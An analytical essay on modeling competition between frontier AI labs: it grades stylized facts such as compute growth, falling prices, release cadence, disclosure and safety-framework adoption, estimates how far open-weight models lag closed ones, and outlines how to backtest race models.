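The economist Nicholas Kaldor coined the term "stylized fact" in 1961 because economic statistics were too messy to summarize accurately. He hoped economists would agree on a few broad tendencies and test their models against them. *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences* (Hirschman, 2016) defines stylized facts as "simple empirical regularities in need of explanation". Crabtree and Fariss would extend the definition to cover causal findings from experiments, but nobody has run an experiment on the AI industry, so the facts below all fit Hirschman's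 definition.

### What makes a fact usable

For example, the claim that labs are releasing models faster needs a definition of a lab and of a release, a measure such as days between releases, and a time period. It should also list known exceptions, since some labs may have slowed down. At least one plausible race model must fail to reproduce the fact, or it will be no more useful for choosing between race models than the flood pattern was in the trout study.

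Hirschman adds that to call something a stylized fact is also to claim that it deserves an explanation. This is a problem for race models, because they are mainly about safety and the best data are about speed. A list of only the best-measured facts would include almost nothing about caution.

The grades below apply to each regularity, not to explanations of it. A firm fact is well measured, and no reasonable change of definition would reverse it. The direction of a moderate fact is probably right, but its size depends on definitions or a few cases. A weak fact is based on press reports or disputed accounts.

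### How many developers stay at the frontier

The number of frontier AI labs varies by source. Epoch AI says in its *AI companies* database that it has "no formal criteria" for choosing firms near the frontier. Segreto's *The Release Clock* covers seven major labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. In July 2026, DemandSphere, a software vendor, was tracking eight American labs, seven Chinese labs and a few elsewhere.

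An analyst could instead count every lab that trails the leader by less than a set number of months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The developers of the best open-weight models would therefore fall within a six-month limit but probably not a three-month one.

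Labs' entry into the race is easier to see than their exit. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic its first Claude model in March 2023, and most of Segreto's other labs followed. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) lists no frontier model from Meta between April 2025 and June 2026. But Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion data center to have more than twice the capacity of today's largest by January 2028, which suggests that Meta hasn't left the race.

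The field has not shrunk to one or two labs, as it should have by now if a lead in AI compounded quickly. Either diffusion or patient investors could explain this. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight labs will be the first to run short of funding, perhaps within the year, and that the effect will appear in their models three to nine months later. If labs drop out when they run out of money rather than when the leader pulls away, funding explains the number of rivals better than diffusion does.

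That several labs remain near the frontier is clear, but the count is uncertain enough that the fact is only moderate.

### Training compute and capital spending

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Together these roughly account for the growth in compute, because 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. If labs had held spending flat, cheaper chips alone would have raised training compute only about 1.5-fold a year.

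Labs' total compute bills have grown at a similar rate. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Across the industry, capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

One sign of slower growth is that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. The top labs' computing power is growing faster than that because they are taking a larger share of the supply, which they can't do forever.

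Labs that match each other's investments would produce this growth, but a single lab with eager customers would too, since larger training runs have consistently given better models. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst could test whether labs respond to each other's spending, as Cockburn and Henderson did for drug companies. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so the analyst should date each response by when the lab signed the contract rather than when the data center opened, which may be long after the rival's move.

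The growth in labs' resources is well established, and it counts against any model that holds those resources fixed, unless the model covers only a short period.

### The price of a given capability

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses the cost of running AI models on standard tests to estimate how the cost of reaching a given score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, that cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on science and mathematics tests. The result for software engineering was similar but much less certain, because it came from only 19 models. With the other models included, the decline was almost half as fast.

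*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the price of a token (a small unit of text) fell roughly 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or about threefold a year. Prices for economy-tier models halve every 1.1 years, which is about a 1.9-fold fall each year. These rates are lower than those Gundlach and colleagues report, partly because Du compares prices within market tiers instead of holding performance fixed.

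The speed at which prices fall also varies with the level of capability. On the science test, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The cost of running the newest and best models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning. A race model should therefore reproduce both a falling price for old capabilities and a rising cost at the frontier.

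Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of competition on prices from that of technical progress. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so its price should stay close to its cost. If closed models get cheaper faster than open ones, the difference may come from shrinking profit margins. As an invented example, suppose that in a year closed models become 6 times cheaper, open models 4.2 times and hardware 1.4 times. Competition then accounts for a factor of 6/4.2, or about 1.4, and better algorithms for 4.2/1.4, or 3. Their actual estimate for algorithms is also about threefold a year, more than they attribute to either hardware or competition.

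Most of the decline could therefore have happened without thinner margins. The race might still have contributed, because labs may have looked for better algorithms to keep up with each other. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes an earlier tenfold fall to both competition and efficiency. The evidence for the falling price is firm, while the evidence for the rising cost at the frontier is moderate because it depends more on which models and tests the researchers chose.

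### Time between major releases

Segreto counted 8 flagship releases by the seven labs from March to December 2023, 12 in 2024 and 24 in 2025. The average gap between releases shrank from 38 days to 29 and then 14. The labs released another 23 in the first half of 2026, or about one every eight days.

A shrinking gap between model releases across the industry doesn't prove that any lab is hurrying, because the gap also shrinks when more labs release models. If four labs each release a model every 120 days, one appears every 30 days on average. With eight such labs, one appears every 15 days.

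Counting by lab avoids this problem. In the year to June 2026, SwiftAlerts counted six major releases by Anthropic, five by OpenAI, four by Google, two by DeepSeek and none by Meta. Since 2023, Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled, OpenAI's had more than doubled, and DeepSeek's had stayed steady. Google's was flat until a burst of releases in 2026.

The two counts are hard to reconcile. SwiftAlerts counted 17 major releases by five labs in a year, while Segreto counted 23 by seven labs in six months. SwiftAlerts left out minor versions and acknowledges that reasonable people would draw the line elsewhere. Tunguz, an investor, finds no increase in major labs' monthly releases since November 2025, and a median of about 3.5 months between large improvements at the frontier. The acceleration may have mostly ended by November 2025, or labs may have been releasing more small updates between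 the large ones before then.

Labs may also time their releases in response to each other. monkfrom.earth's *Four Frontier AI Models Shipped in Eight Days* (2026) describes releases by Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek between April 16 and 24, 2026. But at Segreto's rate of 23 releases in half a year, about two of the roughly 22 eight-day stretches would contain three or more releases by chance. An analyst would need many more clusters to show that labs were reacting to each other.

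It is safest to say that the two most active labs released major models more often in 2026 than in 2023, a fact with moderate support. SwiftAlerts attributes the increase to Anthropic and OpenAI using their AI tools to build the next models faster, but accepts that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often could also explain it.

### How much labs disclose

Secrecy affects how fast capability spreads and how much rivals know about each other. Labs' unpublished methods are hard to count, so the nearest substitute for a count is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about their training data and compute. Google, OpenAI and xAI were among six companies that scored zero for basic information about their models, such as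 size and architecture.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies and gives a rounded average of 41. Part of the fall in the average comes from changes in the index, which raised the standard for several indicators and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without these four, the average would be about 50, so they may account for around half of the decline.

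OpenAI lost 14 points and Meta lost 29, while IBM rose to 95, the highest score in the history of the index. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, which is perhaps better evidence than the scores because it doesn't depend on the new indicators. DemandSphere reports a related decline in the share of newly released models that are open-weight, from 60% in 2024 to 42% in 2026.

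Anthropic redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, which is consistent with a race. But ordinary firms also keep trade secrets, and the threat of copyright lawsuits could lead any company to say less about its training data. The decline in disclosure is moderate, and it is weak evidence about research methods in particular.

### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's precautions. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

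This is hard to reproduce in a model where labs respond to rivals only by cutting safety. The imitating agents in Han and colleagues' model could produce it, provided that a reputation for safety benefits a lab. Law explains some of the later growth, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks. OpenAI has published a second framework to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. To test for imitation, an analyst should use only frameworks that labs adopted before they expected these laws, though when they began to expect them is debatable.

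Publishing a framework is easy, so its existence doesn't show that a lab is careful. Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's had an effect. The company says it developed better methods of blocking dangerous requests in order to comply, and it activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025. The spread of frameworks is much better established than their effect on labs' conduct.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

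OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a clause that lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that, before or while adjusting them, it would confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, which makes OpenAI's caution depend on that of other developers.

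In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do, and with separate recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one company paused while less careful ones continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It adds that this had not yet happened.

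Anthropic described the race mechanism very clearly, but it also gave reasons that would apply without rivals. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and some of the strongest security measures may be impossible for one company to implement alone. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

The current policy still contains commitments for three situations. "Highly capable" here roughly means that a model could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

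| Situation | Anthropic's commitment | Similar mechanism in a race model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead | A longer lead allows more safety (Armstrong and colleagues) |
| Every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay if necessary | Each firm holds back if the others do (Fudenberg and Koh) |
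| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | Firms copy each other (Han and colleagues) |

None of the three covers a close race against careless competitors, which is where safety is lowest in most race models. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances too, but it doesn't promise one. It also expects to often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

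The evidence that safety promises have become more dependent on rivals is moderate. The wording of the promises is not in doubt, but it comes from two labs and describes what they might do.

### Testing time before release

Race models predict that labs will test less when competition is close, and the data are poorest for this prediction. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it was building automated tests that could keep up with more frequent improvements, alongside slower reviews by experts. If tests run faster, a shorter review doesn't necessarily mean less testing. Outsiders also have little information on the quality of a lab's safety tests, and no public archive like the one Hill and Stein used.

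Even a published testing schedule can be ambiguous evidence of a developer's caution. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. Analysts could disagree about whether to score this change as more or less caution.

AI models can also improve faster than labs can test them, even when no lab shortens its tests. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out whether its models posed a biological risk, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

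Data on staffing and budgets don't fill the gap yet. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Globaia, which runs an online dashboard on AI progress, notes that Anthropic dropped a plan for METR to check how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety. That division is the quantity Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model.

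Shorter testing is a weak fact. A modeler shouldn't reject a model for failing to reproduce it.

### Models that labs held back

Labs sometimes delay or restrict a model. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to invited users. OpenAI's handling of Astra later that year is better documented because the company described its decisions as it made them.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. In early August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

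OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models for two weeks, according to SmarterX. The Rundown AI reported that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need.

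OpenAI's pause is hard to reproduce in any model in which a lab never slows down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that weeks earlier, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed a petition acknowledging that no single lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) recounts that OpenAI later said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. This fits models in which slowing down puts a lab at a disadvantage but can still be worthwhile if the danger is high enough.

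A lab with no rivals might have done the same. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI linked its new safeguards to the evidence about Astra and to a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra wasn't involved in that incident. Any company would have reason to stop and tighten security after such an incident.

The pause also cannot show whether rivals slow down when one lab does. Even Anthropic, the most active lab in SwiftAlerts' count, made a major release only about every two months, so two weeks was too short to reveal a change in its pace.

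The case did produce a rare estimate of how much caution slows a developer. OpenAI's expanded monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers. If training carried the same overhead, and training compute continued to grow fivefold a year, the delay would be about six weeks. The real delay could be shorter or longer, because the 20% applies to running models rather than training them, and OpenAI had other safeguards to build.

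Whether OpenAI will act this way again is uncertain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company is rewriting the framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

The evidence that labs sometimes hold models back is moderate. Real cases exist, but outsiders can't tell how common they are because a lab may shelve a model without announcing it.

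### The graded list

| Fact | Grade | Race mechanism it supports | Explanation without a race | A model that would get it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers stay near the frontier | Moderate | Diffusion helps followers keep up | Investors keep funding followers | A lead compounds quickly |
| Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year | Firm | Labs match rivals' investments | Demand, funding and cheaper chips | Labs have fixed resources |
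| A given capability gets several times cheaper each year | Firm | Rivals undercut each other's prices | Better algorithms and chips | The leader keeps its pricing power |
| The best models cost more to run | Moderate | Labs pay heavily for a small lead | Customers want harder tasks done | Each advance lowers the cost of the best model |
| The most active labs release more often | Moderate | Labs fear losing users to newer models | AI tools and larger budgets | A single deployment ends the race |
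| Companies disclose less | Moderate | Secrecy slows rivals | Lawsuits and ordinary trade secrets | Rivals always see each other's work |
| Safety frameworks spread | Firm | Labs copy conduct that pays | Laws and public pressure | Labs respond to rivals only by cutting safety |
| Safety promises depend more on rivals | Moderate | Labs hold back only if others do | Thresholds are hard to measure | Labs set safety without regard to rivals |
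| Labs spend less time testing | Weak | Labs hurry to release first | Automated tests are faster | Competition never affects testing |
| Labs sometimes hold models back | Moderate | High danger makes restraint worthwhile | Security incidents and liability | Labs always race at full speed |

These ten tests are not independent. The same investment pays for larger training runs, more research into efficiency and more frequent releases, so a model that reproduces one of these trends may reproduce the others almost automatically.

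A modeler can check which facts depend on competition by removing the rivals from the model. A model of a single lab with eager customers, generous investors and improving chips could still reproduce the growth in compute and the falling price, the two firm facts about speed. A race model may therefore match both facts, and describe the AI industry well, even if its race mechanism has no effect on the results. The single-lab model could not reproduce safety promises that depend on competitors, or secrecy toward rivals. The modeler could therefore use compute and prices to set the parameters, and keep the facts about secrecy and safety as tests. But most of the evidence on safety conduct comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a model that passes may describe only those two labs.

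## Measuring how long leads last and how fast capabilities spread

Race models can explain why several developers have stayed near the frontier by the size of the leader's lead and how fast its capabilities spread to followers. Analysts can estimate the lead from public test scores. The rate of spread is harder to estimate, because a follower that mostly copies can stay the same distance behind as one that does all its own research.

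### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The capability gap is the difference between the leader and the follower on a capability scale at a given date. The lag is the time since the leader reached the follower's current level. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing.

A lead measured in capability points and a lead measured in months can move in opposite directions. Epoch AI combines results from many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2024 the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, was about 3 points behind the best closed model, yet Epoch AI counts it as having taken 14 months to match GPT-4. Between January and May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points but an average lag of four months.

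The gap in points had grown while the lag in months had shrunk, because the frontier was moving faster. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A leader would open an 8-point gap in about 7 months at the faster rate and about 16 months at the slower one.

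A lab deciding how long it can pause needs to know the catch-up time, which neither of the other measures provides. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both pause, which freezes the gap between them. A follower that secretly resumes at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, but one that resumes after two years needs only 5.7 months because its computing power has kept growing. In another of Gan's examples, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

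### From test scores to a lag

Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. It scores 157.3 on the ECI. The frontier first passed that score on March 5, when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, so K3's lag at release was 133 days, or 4.4 months.

But K3 is only 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, and each score is uncertain by more than 2 points in either direction. An analyst who called this a tie would measure the lag from April 23, when GPT-5.5 Pro surpassed both models. The lag would then be 84 days, or 2.8 months.

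Epoch AI's four-month average comes from a rule of the second kind. To estimate the uncertainty, its researchers repeatedly draw random samples of their test results and recalculate every model's score. They count an open model as level with a closed one if it does better in at least 5% of the samples. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, they took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than it. When they required a strictly higher score instead, the average rose from four months to six, which is closer to the 7 months implied by an 8-point gap.

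Under the 5% rule, noisier scores make it harder to show that the closed model is better, so poor data shortens the estimated lag. A modeler who needs a lag as input should probably use the six-month figure, or run the model with both figures.

A measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and counts the days since a closed model first reached an open model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. If a follower releases a model every four months, and each is two months behind at release, its lag grows from two months to six before each new release and averages four.

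### The estimates side by side

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides recent history into eras with different benchmarks and measures how long open models took to match leading closed models from early in each era. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a version of the ECI built for cybersecurity. The table lists both alongside the general estimates.

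| Source | Period or date | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | ECI, averaged over levels of capability | 3.5 months (90% range 1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | ECI, averaged over days | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| Cloutier and colleagues | From September 2024 | Time to match o1-preview on reasoning | 8.5 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues | From late 2025 | Time to pass Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on agentic tasks | 4.8 and 6 months |
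| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 3, 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3.1 months |

The increase in the estimated lag from 3.5 months to four is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. Epoch AI changed its method between the two estimates, and the range around the earlier one includes four months. The lag also varied widely around the average. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

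Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models need to catch up has halved with each era. A drop from 8.5 months to 4.8 is nearly a halving, but a drop from 8.5 to 6 is less than a third. Three eras provide only two such steps to judge by, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each. They also admit that their benchmarks miss something, since they preferred Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher.

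The choice of test matters even for a single model. The Chinese lab Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Several groups tested it, including CAISI, which evaluates AI models for the US government, and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared it with closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

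| Evaluator | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI | Long cyber exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |
| Epoch AI | ECI, without ties | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months |

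The longest measured lag is twice the shortest, although all the tests used the same AI model. Modelers could cite a respectable source for either figure, so they should choose the test before they first run the race model.

Rescaling an index changes the gap in points but not the lag in time, because the lag depends only on which model scored higher and when. A modeler can therefore compare lags across indexes, but not point gaps such as 8 on the ECI and 31 on Raschka's index. Scores can also change between versions of the same dataset. GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4 points in Epoch AI's May data and 161.7 in a later version, so a modeler should take all scores from the same version.

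### The United States and China

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, though people often read them as comparing China with the United States, because the best open models are Chinese and the best closed ones American. The two comparisons can give different results. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on December 3 by Raschka's method, nearly twice as far behind as K3.1 Pro.

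The measured lag also depends on which date is used. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on October 24, eleven days before the weights came out. Counting from the launch reduces the model's initial lag from 64 days to 53. The launch is the better date for a race between countries, because Moonshot already had the model by then, even though the public couldn't yet download it.

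China was 4.4 months behind in July, based on K3's ECI score, and six months behind in June, based on CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Tom's Hardware reports Mozilla's estimate of four months in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Raschka's estimate, the most recent, is three months. Most estimates fall between three and seven months.

A model that is only a few months behind can still be much less capable. CAISI's full assessment found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models, although it matched a closed American model from four months earlier.

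### How often the lead changes hands

The lab with the best public model, by Epoch AI's scores, changed nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, or about once every four months. OpenAI lost first place to Anthropic or Google five times and won it back four times, after 40, 84, 16 and 23 days. OpenAI's leads lasted between two months and a year.

Many of these lead changes may be noise. Claude 3 Opus took the lead from GPT-4 in February 2024 by 0.3 points, but each score had a 90% range several points wide. The new leader's range was entirely above the old leader's in only one of the nine cases, o1-mini in September 2024. A modeler would estimate the monthly chance of losing the lead at about 23% if they counted every change, but below 3% if they counted only the clear case.

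The contest has stayed close since then. In October, *The Epoch Brief* had Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). In November, it reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

### Gan's follower equation

To get from a lag to a catch-up time, an analyst needs a theory of how followers advance. In Gan's model a follower's speed has two parts:

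follower's speed = a + δG

Here a is the speed of the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. Gan's full model lets a grow with compute and capability, but the main result is easier to see if a is constant.

Suppose the leader halts when the gap is G₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

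dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The solution is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting G(t) to zero gives a catch-up time of ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt.

The lag comes from the period before the halt. If the follower was keeping pace, the leader was also moving at speed a + δG₀, so it had needed G₀/(a + δG₀) months to cover the gap. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

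catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion, u is 0 and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind a halted leader catches up in six months. Diffusion raises the ratio because the follower loses its main source of progress as it approaches the leader.

For example, suppose a leader gains 1 point a month and a follower 6 points behind keeps pace, gaining 0.2 points from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. The lag is six months, u is 4 and δ is about 13% a month. If the leader halts, the follower is still 1.9 points behind six months later and needs another six months to catch up.

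Gan then works backwards, using the formula to calculate u from the AI Futures Project's proposed lag of four to eight months and catch-up time of roughly 12 months.

| Lag | Catch-up time / lag | u | Share of follower's progress from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.0 | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 2.0 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 58% |

In the full model, the share is 81% with a six-month lag. Gan describes this figure as implied by the model, not directly measured, and it depends on a 12-month figure that is itself a judgment.

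Without the 12-month figure, a lag can't identify diffusion. Suppose Epoch AI's four-month lag is exactly right. The follower would then catch a halted leader in 4 months if u is 0, 5.5 months if u is 1, 8 months if u is 4, and 12 months if u is 15.8.

### When the public frontier stood still

No leading lab has paused long enough for anyone to measure how long its rivals take to catch up, but the year after GPT-4's release came close to such a pause. The best public score on Epoch AI's index rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024. Cloutier and colleagues explain that OpenAI built GPT-4's immediate successors to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

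When GPT-4 appeared, the best open model on the index, Meta's LLaMA-65B, was 16.5 points behind it. Mixtral 8x7B halved the gap by December 2023, and Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4's score in June 2024. Open models took about 15 months to nearly match GPT-4, which makes the AI Futures Project's 12-month figure look plausible.

The path fits the simple equation less well. If diffusion had supplied 80% of the followers' progress at the start, they should have slowed by 40% once the gap had halved. Instead they sped up, from about 0.9 points a month before Mixtral to about 1.2 afterwards. This isn't enough to reject Gan's model. LLaMA-65B's score has a 90% range of more than 12 points, and the developers of open models were spending more each year, so faster research of their own could have offset a decline in diffusion. OpenAI was also still working on better models in private.

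### Models that outsiders can't test

Every lag above compares release dates. If the leader finishes a model long before releasing it, the follower is further behind than it seems:

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI held GPT-4 for 218 days between finishing its training and releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. If the leader holds its models for 114 days and a follower holds its own for 30, a public lag of four months means a true lag of about 6.8 months.

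A constant holding time distorts the size of the lag but not its trend. Cloutier and colleagues argue that safety testing can't explain why open models now catch up sooner, because long delays aren't new. Their two cases support this argument, since if holding times really fell from 218 days to 114, the true lag shrank by about three months more than the public one.

As labs become more careful, release dates could make a leader's advantage look smaller than it is. If a leader delays a release by three months for extra testing and its rivals carry on as before, the lag between its release and theirs shrinks by up to three months. A modeler who knows only the release dates would mistake the leader's caution for faster diffusion. Rivals and governments could make the same mistake and believe the race is closer than it is.

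Hidden models also complicate the follower equation. A follower can learn from a released model's outputs, but it needs leaks, new hires or theft to learn from an internal model. Diffusion may therefore depend on the smaller, public gap for some channels and the full internal gap for others, but Gan uses a single gap for all of them.

### Telling copying from independent progress

Followers' scores may also be inflated. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. If tuning adds 2 points to a follower's ECI score, the measured lag is about 1.7 months too short at the frontier's recent speed. Running private tests on every major release would help remove this error but would still measure only the lag.

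One way to estimate diffusion is to measure followers' research effort directly. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, China's own research would run at about 37% of the American speed, and diffusion would have to supply the other 63% for China to keep pace. That gives a u of 1.7, and a six-month lag would mean a catch-up time of 9.4 months. If research speed were proportional to compute, u would be 6.2 and the catch-up time 13.8 months.

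This calculation doesn't need the 12-month judgment, but it is crude because it ignores the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and treats the two countries' researchers and methods as equally good. It would be more accurate with figures for the compute each lab devotes to research and evidence on how much doubling compute speeds up research.

In Gan's equation, diffusion stops when the gap reaches zero, so a follower can't overtake the leader by copying alone. When OpenAI regained first place within weeks, it must therefore have relied on its own research, unless the change was noise. This suggests that the leading American labs may have a much lower u relative to each other than open-weight developers have relative to them. A race model with a single diffusion rate would not capture this difference.

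Evidence also comes from periods when copying becomes harder. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to 佘, Anthropic and others strengthened their defenses against distillation, and Chinese labs then released no major flagship model for about two months, which led critics to conclude that the labs had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro, which 佘 presents as a counterexample. Moonshot had already attributed K3's improvement mainly to its own advances in architecture.

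K3.1 Pro is evidence against the claim that all Chinese progress comes from distillation. It doesn't show how much of the progress does, because Moonshot may have collected outputs before the defenses tightened or found ways around them. A stronger test would compare many followers before and after that change, including some that never relied on the restricted models.

A long slowdown by the leader would show even more clearly how much the follower depends on diffusion. Suppose the leader in the earlier example, which gains 1 point a month and is 6 points ahead, halves its speed. If the follower depends on diffusion for 80% of its progress, the gap falls to 3.9 points after six months and 3.0 after a year, then settles at about 2.3. If the follower does all its own research, the gap is 3.0 points after six months and zero after a year.

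After six months the two cases differ by less than a point, which is smaller than the uncertainty in a single ECI score. An analyst would probably have to watch for most of a year to tell them apart, and would need to know that the leader had slowed down and wasn't just holding back releases.

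## Backtesting a race model on 2022 to 2026

A backtest runs a model with only the data available at a past date and compares its output with what followed. Frontier labs have competed in public long enough for modelers to run two or three backtests. Because the outcomes are already known, modelers don't have to wait years for results, but they can easily let that knowledge influence the model without meaning to.

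### Moving the cutoff forward

The usual design uses a rolling cutoff:

1. Choose a cutoff, such as December 31, 2023, and freeze the model's equations and the data as they stood that day.
2. Set every parameter from those data alone.
3. Forecast a fixed list of outputs for the next twelve months.
4. Make baseline forecasts of the same outputs, at least "no change" and "the recent trend continues".
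5. Compare all the forecasts with the outcomes.
6. Move the cutoff to December 31, 2024, add the new year of data, refit the parameters by the same method and repeat.

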